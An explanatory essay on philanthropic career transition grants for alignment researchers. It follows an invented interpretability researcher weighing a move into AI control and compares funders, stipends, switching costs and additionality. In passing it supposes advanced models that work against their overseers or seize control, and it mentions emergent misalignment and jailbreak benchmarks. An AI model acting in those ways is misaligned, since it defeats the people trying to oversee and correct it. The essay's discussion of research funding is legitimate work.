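# Career transition grants and the redirection of specialized alignment researchers

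## What a transition grant is meant to pay for

A career transition grant is money paid to an individual for a limited period to prepare for or begin a different line of work. Philanthropic funders offer such grants in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. The grants plainly suit people who want to join the field, but it is less clear how much they help people already in it who want to change direction.

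Hanna, an invented researcher, has spent five years trying to break trained neural networks into small components, describe the computation each one performs, and confirm those descriptions by experiment. She now doubts that anyone will manage this for a large model soon enough to be useful. She would rather work on AI control, where researchers assume that a model may be working against them and design procedures for getting useful work out of it anyway. She knows the field's vocabulary but few of its methods, and estimates that she would need nine months before her contribution to a control team outweighed the effort of teaching her.

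Both lines of work belong to alignment research, which broadly tries to make AI systems behave as they should, though researchers disagree about what that means. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three ideals: systems that reliably do what their developers intend, systems that don't worsen harmful social trends, and systems that don't pursue goals of their own to the point of escaping human control. These can conflict. Training a chatbot to invent fewer facts makes it more reliable and may slow the spread of misinformation, but someone who worries about a takeover can object that it also makes a possibly hostile system more competent. Hanna took up her old work because she worried about a takeover, and she is drawn to control for the same reason, although its methods are different.

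A research agenda is a connected set of questions and methods that a researcher or group pursues over years. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual catalogue, lists dozens of them. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the field, so the catalogue is more reliable on how many directions exist than on the merits of any one. New agendas can emerge quickly. The catalogue describes emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow bad behavior can make it misbehave broadly, as a new agenda that soon produced a lot of work. A researcher who chose an agenda five years ago had fewer options than one choosing today.

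The number of researchers who change agenda depends partly on how finely agendas are divided. The catalogue lists the full reverse engineering of models separately from "pragmatic interpretability", which applies lighter tools to concrete safety problems, but Hanna could probably move from one to the other in weeks. Here, a specialist is someone who has worked on one agenda for several years, and the relevant moves are those that take months of relearning, like Hanna's move to control.

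### Grants, bridges and fellowships

A transition grant would pay Hanna's living costs for nine months while she read, reproduced published control experiments and wrote something a control team could judge. She would set her own curriculum and could drop it if it went badly. Under its current *Career Transition Grants* programme, BlueDot Impact expects recipients to work full-time and expects their plans to change.

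Bridge funding keeps a researcher working between one source of income and the next. Universities tend to use the term strictly. UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Funding Guidelines* reserve the money for established projects that have lost outside support, and rule out new research directions and faculty salaries. The University of Oklahoma's *Bridge Funding Investment Program* requires the money to connect an old award with an expected new one. Rules like these would keep Hanna on the research agenda she wants to leave. Bridge funding in a looser sense could still help her. If her present contract ended in June and a control team promised her a job from September, it would pay for the summer. She would still need funding for her nine months of learning.

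A retraining fellowship funds a period of supervised learning in a new field, usually with a named mentor. The US National Institutes of Health offer one, described in *PA-23-263*, to experienced scientists who want to make major changes in the direction of their research. One of the institutes, NIEHS, offers up to two years of support to people with at least seven years of research experience since their doctorate, who must first find an active investigator in the new area to supervise them. The Simons Foundation's *Applications Open for Next Class of Pivot Fellows* (2026) advertises a one-year version for mathematicians and natural scientists. For Hanna, such a fellowship would mean nine months inside a control team, with someone whose job included correcting her. She would have less freedom than on a transition grant, but people working on control would have seen her work by the time she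 needed a reference.

### Entry, redirection and departure

Funders often use "transition" to describe different kinds of moves. A software engineer who takes a degree in machine learning and then joins a safety team has entered the field. If Hanna moves to control, she will have redirected, going from specialist in one alignment agenda to beginner in another. A specialist who leaves alignment for a job elsewhere has departed.

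Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is a single scheme open to people already pursuing careers in reducing catastrophic risk, people moving into them from other work, and people just starting out. *Support for career development and transitions*, published when the organisation was still called Open Philanthropy, gives one total for such support, $6,725,013 for 2022 to 2024, and lists it under the aim of growing and empowering the community. The total is not broken down, so it is unclear how much of the money, if any, went to people in Hanna's position.

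The distinction matters because entry brings someone into alignment from an employer outside the field, while redirection moves someone who already works in it. When Hanna moves to control, her old agenda loses her, so the benefit is the difference between what she achieves in control and what she would have achieved by staying. If her doubts about the old agenda are mistaken, that difference may be negative, and the funder will have paid to make the field slightly worse off.

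Departures are the hardest of these moves to classify. *I'm leaving AI alignment*, a first-person account on the forum LessWrong, describes a four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher, with nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020. Two funds then rejected the writer's applications, and the writer saw no other promising source of funding. After four years of trying, the writer could reasonably be classified as either a specialist who left or a newcomer who failed to enter the field. The classification also depends on what counts as alignment research. If Hanna left to study bias in hiring software, she would still be doing alignment research under one of the ideals that Jha and colleagues describe, but a funder that pays only for work on catastrophic risk would probably record a departure.

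### What a switch costs

The switching cost is everything a researcher gives up or risks by changing direction. For Hanna, it includes the research that her five years of experience would let her produce if she stayed, but not the five years themselves, which are a sunk cost. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, defines sunk costs as those already incurred that nobody can change, and excludes them from decisions about what to do next. Hanna would also face forgone pay, time spent learning, lost output, lost standing and the risk of finding no job at the end. Cash covers the pay and the time directly and some of the job risk, but it does little for output or standing.

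Lost pay is the easiest part to calculate. If a researcher earns $10,000 a month and the grant pays $6,000, they lose $36,000 over nine months, and a larger grant would cover that loss. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes settling on $5,000 a month, which sounds like a lot to a student but is low compared with the market rate for a software developer or machine learning engineer. That money also had to cover social insurance, unpaid days spent on accounts and taxes, and savings for periods without income. A grant equal to a researcher's salary can therefore still leave them worse off.

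A grant can pay for the time it takes to learn a new field. In Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid-career pivot* (2024), the string theorist Nabil Iqbal, who was trying to get into machine learning, recalls that a heavy teaching load left hardly any time to learn something new. A fellowship then released Iqbal from teaching for a year. It did not reduce the amount Iqbal had to learn, which a good mentor is more likely to help with.

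Output falls during the transition. In Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields*, the climate researcher Maria Molina describes the common expectation that changing direction slows scientists down because they have new concepts to learn. Hanna would publish little for nine months, and some of her half-finished experiments would never be published. She could try to switch gradually. The experimental physicist Mark Raizen told Physics Today that this is the safe way, but that people absorbed in a new field often lose interest in the old one before they have wound down their work in it. A funder could pay a junior colleague to finish Hanna's experiments, but the colleague couldn't supply her judgement about which ones are worth finishing.

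A researcher's standing is even harder to replace. Mark Bowick, who has worked in both string theory and soft-matter theory, told the magazine that early in a pivot "you are like a beginning graduate student" to the new field, while colleagues in the old one think you are "washed up". Larry Abbott, a particle physicist who became a neuroscientist in the 1980s, remembers being terrified, unknown and without grants or students. His mentor, the neuroscientist Eve Marder, helped by co-authoring papers with him, which gave him some legitimacy among people who had no other reason to listen. The work itself may also have less impact, since researchers who study science have measured a "pivot penalty" that grows as people move further from what they did before.

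Hanna may also find that nobody hires her when the nine months are up. The writer who left alignment knew of no organisation in the field that would take on a remote worker. A longer grant gives her more time to search, and a funder can offer follow-on money to those who finish, as the Simons Foundation does. But neither creates a vacancy on a control team unless the funder also pays for the team.

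Most of this testimony comes from physicists who switched and were mostly glad they did. The magazine did not interview people who considered a move and decided against it, who would know more about what stops one. Many of the people it did interview also had a university post to fall back on. Abbott credits tenure with giving researchers the security to take such risks. An alignment specialist living from grant to grant has no such security, so the job risk is probably greater in alignment. Alignment researchers who switch may lose less standing, because the field is small and a control researcher may well have read Hanna's papers, but this is a guess.

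### Additionality

Suppose Hanna gets her grant and a year later is doing good work in control. The grant may have caused this, or she may have been about to resign and make the move anyway, living on her savings. Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the money. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide*, written for British housing and regeneration projects, uses the term the same way.

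Suppose a funder gives ten specialists $50,000 each, and a year later eight of them are working on new agendas. If five of those eight would have moved without a grant, the grants produced three additional moves. Each additional move therefore cost about $167,000, compared with $62,500 if all eight are counted. The other seven grants, worth $350,000, went to five people who would have moved anyway and two who did not move. What Works Growth's *Understanding additionality and deadweight*, an introduction for local officials, calls money that changes nothing deadweight and says most policies will have some.

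However, writing off all seven grants may be too harsh, because a grant also makes a difference if it brings a move forward. If the money led two of the five people who would have moved anyway to do so six months earlier, the funder bought a combined year of work in the new agendas. BlueDot Impact asks applicants to show what the money would change, whether that is the timing, focus, ambition, quality or likelihood of the move. They need not show that the transition would be impossible without a grant. Coefficient Giving instead looks for candidates who cannot find enough money elsewhere or can find it only with significant restrictions.

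Either way, someone has to estimate what would have happened without the grant, because a researcher's situation rarely stays the same. Hanna's employer might lose faith in the old agenda and move her whole team to control. A rival lab might hire her and train her on full pay. The grant should be compared with whichever of these was likely, but nobody can observe what would have happened to someone who took the money.

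What a grant would add in Hanna's case depends on what is keeping her from moving, and there are three competing views. The first is that specialists who doubt their agenda stay because they cannot afford months without a salary, so a grant lets them move. The second is that transition grants mainly bring newcomers into alignment, because the same sum is more likely to change an outsider's plans than a specialist's. The third is that specialists stay because they would lose the expertise and standing they have built up, and replacing their income does not restore those.

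## The grants on offer and their conditions

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave $150,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, for a retraining project. MIRI planned to offer stipends and guidance to promising programmers and other technical people who were considering a move into AI safety. It expected each person to need three to six months, according to the funder's description of the grant, which is reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*. If each person received $5,000 a month and nothing went to overheads, the grant would have supported five to ten people.

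In 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund began paying individuals to study. The fund was a pool of donations that EA Funds managed for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) describes one of the first study grants, which gave Orpheus Lummis $10,000 to learn current AI techniques and read about AI safety before starting a doctorate in machine learning. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the grant, was probably less sure of it than of any other he recommended that round, and took some comfort that it was the smallest.

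Open Philanthropy also ran an early-career funding programme, which it later renamed career development and transition funding. The programme now takes applicants at any career stage, which matters for specialists because someone with five years of research experience would have struggled to qualify as early-career.

### Coefficient Giving

In June 2025, Open Philanthropy updated its published total for this programme to $7,486,651 for 2022 to 2025. That is about $760,000 more than the earlier figure for 2022 to 2024. Both totals include careers in biosecurity as well as AI, and neither is published with the number of grants, so outsiders cannot work out the size of a typical award.

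The terms don't set a minimum, maximum or standard length. Coefficient Giving will pay for graduate degrees, unpaid internships, postdocs, professional certificates, independent study and periods of exploration. Applicants send a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, with a short budget, a CV and any university transcripts. The funder aims to decide within six weeks and sometimes consults outside advisors or holds a brief interview. The proposal and statement would give Hanna about 500 words to explain why she doubts the agenda she has worked on for five years and why she would do better in control research. That is probably enough if the evaluator already follows both debates, but rather little otherwise.

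The rule that candidates must lack adequate funding elsewhere could work in a specialist's favour. Hanna would not need a grant if her employer kept paying her while she learned control. But if it would pay her only to continue her old research, she could argue that the salary comes with a significant restriction, which the rule allows for. The terms give the example of graduate students whose funding limits what they can research, but the same reasoning seems to apply to her.

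Once the grant begins, recipients must tell the funder about any other income, including wages and fellowships. The funder may then change the grant's amount or timeframe. Students must also report changes to their enrolment. The terms do not mention regular progress reports or a requirement to work full-time.

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving started evaluating applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which it expected to do for several weeks. It kept the final decision. Anyone who applied to both funders during that period probably didn't get two fully independent opinions. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for funding* has since listed the programme as open, within the organisation's Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund.

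The programme's own description includes nine examples of people it might support. Three of them want a degree or an internship: a final-year undergraduate hoping to do graduate work in machine learning, someone with an unpaid place at a biosecurity think tank in view, and someone who wants to study law or public policy before working in government. The other six want time to study or look around:

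- a former senior machine learning engineer at an AI company, for six months
- a recent physics PhD, for six months of machine learning and interpretability projects
- a software engineer seeking certificates in information security, for three months
- an experienced management consultant, for three months
- a computational biologist who wants to work on screening orders for synthetic DNA, for four months
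- a professor in a technical field, for a year's sabbatical exploring AI safety or governance

None of the nine is an alignment researcher changing research agendas. The professor is closest to Hanna in seniority. The biologist's move is most like Hanna's, since each would be learning a new specialty within a broad discipline they already know. But the professor and the biologist both start outside the work the programme exists to support. The physicist would move into interpretability, the kind of work Hanna wants to leave.

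The list is weak evidence about who gets the money. Coefficient Giving offers it as a few examples among many, and a funder has good reason to describe people who might not realise they are eligible. Someone who has worked in alignment for five years has probably heard of the programme already. Still, the examples may affect who applies, because a specialist who sees nobody like themselves among the nine could easily conclude that the grants are for other people.

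The written scope includes people already in the field, so Hanna could apply. She would have to describe how nine months of study would help her enter a career where she could make a substantial contribution. Since she arguably has such a career now, her application would depend on showing that she could contribute more by working on control. The terms don't specify how an evaluator would compare her current work with work on control.

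Open Philanthropy has also paid other organisations to help people change careers. In June 2024 it gave Consultants for Impact $318,000 to pilot a transition fellowship, according to Longterm Wiki's *Consultants for Impact — Career Transition Fellowship*. Consultants for Impact works with current, former and prospective consultants, so this money too was mostly for people coming from other fields.

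### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot Impact, which also runs courses on AI safety, has a much newer programme. BlueDot's *The Bridge* announced grants in March 2026 for people with a strong track record who were ready to leave their current career. The selection process was still being designed. The grants were never bridge funding, despite the name. By April BlueDot was accepting proposals, but only from its own course participants, alumni, facilitators and active community members. It has since dropped that restriction.

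The grants now range from $20,000 to $200,000. By late November 2026, BlueDot had awarded 84 grants totaling $5.3 million, or about $63,000 each on average, according to BlueDot Impact's *Grants*. An average grant would give Hanna about $7,000 a month for nine months. The average may be a poor guide to what she would get, because grant sizes vary widely and BlueDot agrees the amount and duration with each recipient.

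If BlueDot made no grants before April, it committed the whole $5.3 million in about eight months. Open Philanthropy's total averages a little over $2 million a year, assuming it covers three and a half years. Coefficient Giving may have sped up since then, but on the published figures BlueDot has been funding transitions at nearly four times its rate.

The application form for these grants takes about 45 minutes, and applicants can expect a decision in about two weeks. BlueDot Impact asks for work samples, milestones, a budget and an explanation of how the work could reduce catastrophic risk. It may also contact a reference, and it interviews selected applicants. It looks for people who think clearly when their plans are uncertain. Above all, it looks for "evidence that you are already moving", meaning concrete recent action rather than intentions.

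Hanna would do well on part of this. BlueDot considers AI safety work the most useful evidence of ability, and she has five years of it, while a newcomer would have to rely on achievements in another field. But her interpretability papers don't show that she is moving towards control, so it would help her to reproduce at least one control experiment before applying. One of BlueDot's Rapid Grants, which go up to $20,000, could pay for that. BlueDot has made 1,359 of these grants, averaging about $3,200.

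It is less clear that Hanna fits the programme's stated purpose of helping people move full-time into AI safety or biosecurity, because she already works full-time in AI safety. But the permitted uses include fixing a specific gap in skill or experience and building evidence that one can contribute at a higher level, and her nine months would do both. BlueDot could fund her within its rules, although they were probably written with a different kind of applicant in mind.

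BlueDot's full-time rule means grantees cannot hold even a part-time role alongside the grant. Hanna could not keep working two days a week at her old job to finish her experiments, so she could not make the gradual switch that Raizen recommended. She would also send a weekly update on what she had produced and learned and any decisions she faced. She would talk regularly with a contact at BlueDot and write a short report at the end. BlueDot may follow up with her later to improve its future decisions.

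If Hanna found a full-time role after five months, she would return whatever money was left. BlueDot could then spend it on someone else, and Hanna would be no worse off while the new job lasted. But she could not save the last four months' money as a cushion, which someone who moves from one short contract to the next might value more than the grant's nominal size suggests.

Unlike Coefficient Giving, BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's degree or a doctorate, because it thinks most people have more direct routes into the work. It also cannot send money to about two dozen countries and territories, including China, India and Russia, while Coefficient Giving accepts applicants from anywhere.

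### How the Long-Term Future Fund set stipends

The Long-Term Future Fund supported people learning new skills, but it also funded research, podcasts, workshops and new organisations, so not all of its grants were for career transitions. When it moved to year-round applications in 2021, EA Funds would consider requests from $1,000 to $500,000, and occasionally more. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, a mean of about $37,000, and accepted 37.4% of applications.

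The fund also explained how it decided what to pay individuals. Its usual rule of thumb, especially for new and unproven recipients, was industry pay minus 30%. A fund manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work at a company in the same place, then compared 70% of that figure with the amount requested. If the two were close, the applicant got the requested amount. Otherwise, the manager considered adjusting the grant, and was more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one.

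If Hanna could earn $200,000 a year in industry, the rule would give her $140,000 a year, or $105,000 for nine months. Habryka thought this was a reasonable middle ground because talented people would go to industry if stipends were much lower, while much higher stipends would attract people who mainly wanted a good income with little supervision.

Habryka also thought that self-employed people should receive 20 to 40% more than employees, to cover their extra costs. That would raise Hanna's $140,000 to between $168,000 and $196,000 a year. The fund's description of its usual procedure doesn't include this increase, and without it her $140,000 would be worth about $100,000 to $117,000 as an ordinary salary. Her real pay cut would then be 42 to 50%, rather than 30%.

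One reader asked why the fund used industry pay as its benchmark when academic pay is lower. Someone replied that professors also receive prestige and tenure, which the fund couldn't offer, so it had to offer more money.

The grants may be too small for the most sought-after specialists. Caleb Parikh, then the director of EA Funds, noted that some recipients could earn over $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies. Nine months at 70% of $400,000 comes to $210,000, which is slightly above BlueDot's current maximum and more than three times its mean grant.

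The fund's eligibility rules covered people at the start of their careers, people considering a shift to higher-impact work and people with several years' experience. Another reader remarked that this seemed to include everyone. However, applicants had to show they had the skills for the work or study they proposed.

The fund also supported a specialist whose research questions changed. It gave Alex Turner $30,000 in 2020 to study why AI systems might seek power and another $30,000 in 2021 to work on avoiding side effects. It then approved $220,000 for a year of research on interpretability and on shard theory, an account of how training shapes an AI system's values. These grants paid for research and included no time for retraining, so they differ from what Hanna needs. But Habryka recommended the last one despite being unexcited about much of the research Turner had chosen, because he thought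 Turner did it well. A fund manager who judges researchers this way has less reason to object when one changes direction.

### The fund closes

EA Funds announced on 11 August 2026 that it was closing the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Its managers wanted to spend their time on other work, and they noted that many other funders had set up large programmes since 2017, including career transition grants. There was also some legal friction, and EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* lists grants to individuals among the unusual kinds that had caused disproportionate trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism, where the fund was based.

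About $2.8 million of the remaining money is for existing applicants and other projects that the previous managers choose. Much of it will go through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka started where several funders use the same evaluators and share the cost of projects they all like. EA Funds transferred almost all applications to the platform when applicants had given permission, and applicants with a pending request will still get an answer. Lightcone Commons expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with further rounds roughly every three months. It accepts individuals, so Hanna could apply there too.

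The other $0.9 million or so went to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which takes applications at any time. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and describes grants above $300,000 as rare. Individuals can apply, and the fund's scope includes training for researchers. Its terms don't mention the 70% rule.

The new fund, however, is meant to make it easier to start organisations. EA Funds argued in its announcement that the field already has plenty of courses, fellowships and study grants for developing people, but too few organisations to employ them. A specialist who wants nine months to read and run experiments is eligible, but the fund was not set up to find applicants like her. She might benefit indirectly if the fund helps someone start a control team, which will have vacancies.

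### Bridge funding in alignment

The clearest early argument for bridge funding in the field came with a 2019 grant of $30,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund to Tegan McCaslin, who studied AI strategy rather than technical alignment. She had recently left the research group AI Impacts and was looking for another research position. Habryka argued that someone who has already shown skill and earned trust is easier to move into a new position than a complete outsider, who may need a few years to reach that point. He also argued that researchers without savings go into "emergency mode" when a job ends, taking whatever brings in money soonest when they should be working out what went wrong and where to go next.

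Habryka's first reason is one of the few published arguments for funding people already in the field, and it also applies to Hanna. But it is a fund manager's judgement about one grant, and he did not compare McCaslin's results with those of a newcomer who received the same amount.

Bridge funding became much more urgent in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had promised money to people working on AI risk, among others, and some of them never received it. On 13 November Nonlinear, a small organisation in the effective altruism movement, offered grants of under $10,000 to Future Fund recipients whom that amount would help substantially. The application took less than ten minutes. The budget was small and came from Nonlinear's staff and private donors.

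Open Philanthropy paused most of its funding for work on the long-term future but promised money where needed to avoid "costly disruptions to core grantees' work". On 16 November it invited applications from people whose Future Fund money had not arrived, people who had received money but wanted to set it aside in case they had to return it, and anyone else whose funding the collapse had affected. Their work had to concern AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism community. It said it would judge applications by its usual standard, which it expected to raise, while giving some weight to stability and continuity.

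Emergency money on these terms would mostly have kept researchers on their existing work. One applicant reported being asked on the form for the material previously sent to the Future Fund and told not to write anything new. This made sense in a crisis, when people had rent to pay and no time to write a new proposal. But it also gave researchers with doubts about their agenda no obvious occasion to raise them.

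The number of alignment researchers the scheme helped is unknown. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* lists it among the year's grants for growing the effective altruism community but gives no amount. Five months after the launch, a reader commented on the announcement to ask how much money the scheme had given out and to how many people, but nobody replied there.

The crisis also weakened the Long-Term Future Fund, which might otherwise have filled the gaps. At the end of 2022, the fund raised its standard for grants to a level that would have ruled out 28% of those it made earlier that year. By mid-2023 it had less than $1 million in reserve and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants it still considered worth making. A researcher who had planned to live on one of those grants needed bridge funding when the usual source of it was short of money.

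Some funders in other fields make a closing grant when they decide not to renew someone's support, to give the person time to find something else. Closing grants do not appear in the published terms of the alignment programmes. If Hanna's current funder lost faith in her agenda before she did, she would have to apply to one of the open programmes like anyone else.

| Programme | Amount | Length | Who can apply | Duties and status |
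|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, career development and transition funding | No published range; $7,486,651 in total for 2022 to 2025 | No standard length; study examples run from three months to a year | Any career stage, any country | Report other income; open |
| BlueDot Impact, Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000; mean about $63,000 | Varies by recipient | People ready to work full-time on a transition; some countries excluded | Weekly updates, final report, return of unspent money; open |
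| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | No standard length | Individuals and organisations with early-stage projects | No duties in the published terms; open |
| EA Funds, Long-Term Future Fund | Just under $35 million across more than 820 grants since 2017 | Varied by recipient | Existing applicants only | Closing since August 2026 |

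## The case that money is what holds researchers back

Suppose Hanna has savings for three months, needs nine months to learn AI control, and has an employer who will pay her only to continue her interpretability work. A bank might lend to a medical student, because doctors usually earn enough to repay the loan, but it probably wouldn't lend to Hanna while she studies AI control. If her research makes a dangerous model easier to contain, many people will benefit, but hardly any of them will pay her for it. She could therefore be right to want to move and still be unable to afford it. A grant of about $60,000 would solve that problem.

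The strongest version of the funders' case assumes that able people want to move but can't go months without pay, that a modest grant solves this problem, and that moving earlier is valuable when AI advances quickly.

Some evidence suggests that researchers are open to moving. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* described 21 research areas and gave separate reading advice to anyone new to the field or open to exploring several areas, so the funder evidently didn't expect every applicant to be committed to one agenda. But this is weak evidence of how many specialists want to change, and nobody seems to have counted them.

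The assumption about pay goes back to MIRI's retraining project. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI believed stipends would make it easier for people to leave their jobs and focus full-time on safety. MIRI was thinking of programmers, who tend to earn more than researchers at nonprofits. If they needed stipends, Hanna probably needs one even more.

A modest grant can be enough because it only has to last until someone else starts paying. If a control team hires Hanna after nine months, her new employer pays for her research from then on, and the funder has started her second career for less than a year's salary.

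The argument about timing depends on how long researchers have left to make a difference. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that AI agents smarter than any living human may exist within a couple of years. If only the next 24 months matter, a grant that lets someone move four months sooner adds a sixth of the most they could contribute in that time. Over a 20-year career, the same four months would be less than 2% of the total.

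However, a short deadline also means that retraining takes up a larger share of a specialist's remaining time. If Hanna has 24 months and spends nine of them learning, she has 15 left for control work, so each of those months must be worth at least 1.6 months of her old work to justify the move. With ten years left, the figure is only about 1.08. A software engineer gives up no alignment research during those nine months. Short timelines are therefore a better argument for bringing in newcomers quickly than for retraining specialists, unless the specialist's old agenda has become nearly worthless, as Hanna suspects hers has.

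### Two people who took the money

Coefficient Giving publishes accounts of four past recipients, two of which fit this argument well. Alexandra Souly was working on cloud automation as a software engineer at Microsoft when a BlueDot course persuaded her that AI safety was urgent. A grant let her quit without financial uncertainty, gave her a summer to prepare, and paid for a master's degree in machine learning at University College London. She has since spent two years at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, where she now looks for signs of misalignment.

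Bryce Cai had studied chemistry and mathematics and co-founded a startup that made computational biology tools easier to use. After health problems in 2023, he reconsidered his career and decided to work on AI safety. His grant covered living expenses for three to six months and a week's visit to Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Cai planned to work through introductory projects in interpretability, control and related subjects, but dropped the plan when SecureBio offered him an internship. There he built a test of how well AI agents can use biological tools to design proteins, and SecureBio later hired him full-time. Cai says the grant "took a large weight off" his back, and estimates that without it he would have made the move several months later.

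That estimate is more modest than the funders' case needs. By Cai's own account, the grant mainly let him move sooner, and he doesn't say that he would have stayed out of AI safety without it. The size of his grant isn't public, but BlueDot's average is $63,000. If a grant of that size brings a move forward by four months, the funder pays about $189,000 for each additional year of work. That is close to the $200,000 that Hanna might earn in industry. It is a fair price if the work is good, but a bargain only if work done now is worth much more than work done later.

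The funder chose these accounts, presumably because they ended well. A recipient who studied for six months and then returned to cloud automation would be less likely to appear on its website. Both people were also new to alignment and had no agenda in the field to abandon. Souly gave up a software job, and Cai had been running a biology startup.

Souly did change direction after she arrived. At university she worked on how several AI agents learn to cooperate. During an internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, she moved from value learning, where a system infers what people want, to the safety of language models. There she helped build a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The internship and then a job seem to have supported her through these changes, and the account doesn't mention a second grant. But she hadn't spent several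 years on any of these subjects, so she had less to lose than Hanna.

### Whether small pushes work on established people

Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, makes a broader case for influencing other people's careers in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to do useful work for life probably achieves more than they would by spending that time on the work themselves, and could almost double their own lifetime impact. This only works if careers are fairly easy to influence. Bergal thinks they are, citing surveys of what shaped people's careers and eight individual stories.

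Some of the pushes in these stories were very small. At a retreat, someone offered a student named Max a job teaching at a machine learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He had expected to be in the San Francisco Bay Area for three days and stayed six weeks. The teaching led to an internship, where he met the person who later offered him a job. Bergal speculates that events like this, especially in person and among people at a similar stage, make a career change feel like a serious possibility to someone who had only considered it in the abstract.

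None of this shows that Max was short of money. In Bergal's summaries of the eight stories, only one person receives an individual grant. Marius Hobbhahn used money from the Long-Term Future Fund to do safety research on the side in 2022, and later paused a doctorate and founded Apollo Research. The others mostly moved after they read a book, joined a student group, met someone or took part in a programme. Some of those programmes will have paid them, so income may have mattered more than it appears from the summaries. But Bergal's evidence is mainly about how easily people can be influenced, which doesn't depend on their being poor.

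It is also mainly about students. A student who takes a semester off can go back to university if the experiment fails, while Hanna can't count on getting her old job back. She has already read the books and met the people. She may still not know what control researchers do all day, so a week's visit to a control team could help her decide and would cost far less than nine months' pay. If the visit convinced her to switch, she would then need the money to do it.

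Bergal does want some established people to move. Larger organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, are now hiring for technical and policy work, and she thinks many of the people they hire would achieve more by founding a capacity-building organisation or joining one early. To encourage them, she lists organisations that are hiring and offers up to 20 calls of at least 15 minutes each. Her team also accepts funding applications, but most of what she offers is closer to recruitment than income support.

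One of the people she quotes received a Coefficient Giving career grant and a fellowship. They say that these made them a useful contributor much sooner, but that they would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway. Cai's estimate has the same form as this account.

### What happens when research money stops

The best evidence that researchers can't easily go without pay comes from American biomedical science. The NIH's main research grant, the R01, usually runs for four or five years, after which the head of the lab applies to renew it. The money for a successful renewal sometimes arrives late. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) used these delays to study what happens to the people whose salaries depend on the grant.

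The study looked only at grants that the NIH eventually renewed, so no lab in it lost funding because reviewers had permanently rejected its project. About a fifth of renewals between 2005 and 2018 came after a funding gap of more than 30 days. The study linked university payroll data to tax and employment records and compared how careers changed in labs with and without a gap. The two groups were similar beforehand, except that the labs with a gap had published slightly more, which makes it unlikely that they were worse labs.

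The study covered about 4,200 people in 600 labs that relied on a single R01. Where funding continued without a gap, the share of people with no recorded job in the United States rose from 4.2% in the year before the grant expired to 12.3% five years after. A funding gap added another 3 percentage points. About half of these additional people seem to have left the country, and most of them published less afterwards. Among people who kept working in the United States, those from labs with a gap earned 20% less than those from labs without one, but this comparison is less reliable because it leaves out everyone who stopped working there.

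The increase was 6.1 percentage points for postdocs and graduate students but close to zero for faculty. A second grant also protected staff, as a gap had no detectable effect on employment among the roughly 13,500 people in labs with more than one R01. Tham (2020) explains why in *Science, Interrupted*. Interrupted labs cut their spending by over 90% at the lowest point, mostly by paying employees less, but they cut less when they had other grants.

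Tham and colleagues found no stronger effect from funding gaps of more than 90 days than from gaps of one to three months. A lab doesn't know in advance how long it will have to wait, so people may leave because they can't plan. One scientist recalled a technician who had already started another job by the time the money came. If alignment researchers behave similarly, a quick and definite answer from a funder could matter as much as the size of the grant. Coefficient Giving aims to decide within six weeks, which is longer than the shortest gaps in the study.

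Alignment specialists on short contracts are in much the same position as the postdocs, which supports the assumption that months without pay are a serious obstacle. Hanna wants nine months, about three times the typical gap in the interrupted grants.

But the study shows that money keeps people in a job, not that it moves them to a new subject. Steady funding for interpretability helps keep Hanna in interpretability, and the study doesn't suggest that taking the money away would move her to more useful work. If a funder let an unpromising agenda's grants lapse, hoping its researchers would turn to control, the younger ones might leave research altogether.

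A grant may also fail to help people leave a job if their right to stay in the country depends on it. The effect of a gap was smaller and statistically insignificant for staff born outside the United States, and Tham and colleagues think visa rules may be one reason. If Hanna's visa required her to stay with her current employer, a grant covering nine months of living costs would not let her resign.

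### Staff leaving AI companies

Many of the people this argument should fit work at AI companies. On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped create modern AI, asked staff to consider whether they wanted to be part of an effort that may be endangering humanity. If worried staff stay because they would lose income by leaving, a funder's offer to replace that income should lead people to leave.

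No funder appears to have made that offer. Six searches of news and the web found no programme set up to pay people who resign from AI companies. They could apply to the general schemes, and Coefficient Giving's list of possible applicants includes a former senior engineer at an AI company, but one who is new to AI risk. OpenAI (2026) announced a safety fellowship in April, but it is for researchers outside the company, so it does little for employees who want to leave. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has more than $200 million in commitments from the governments of Canada and Germany. It could hire some leavers, but only those who want to do its kind of research would benefit.

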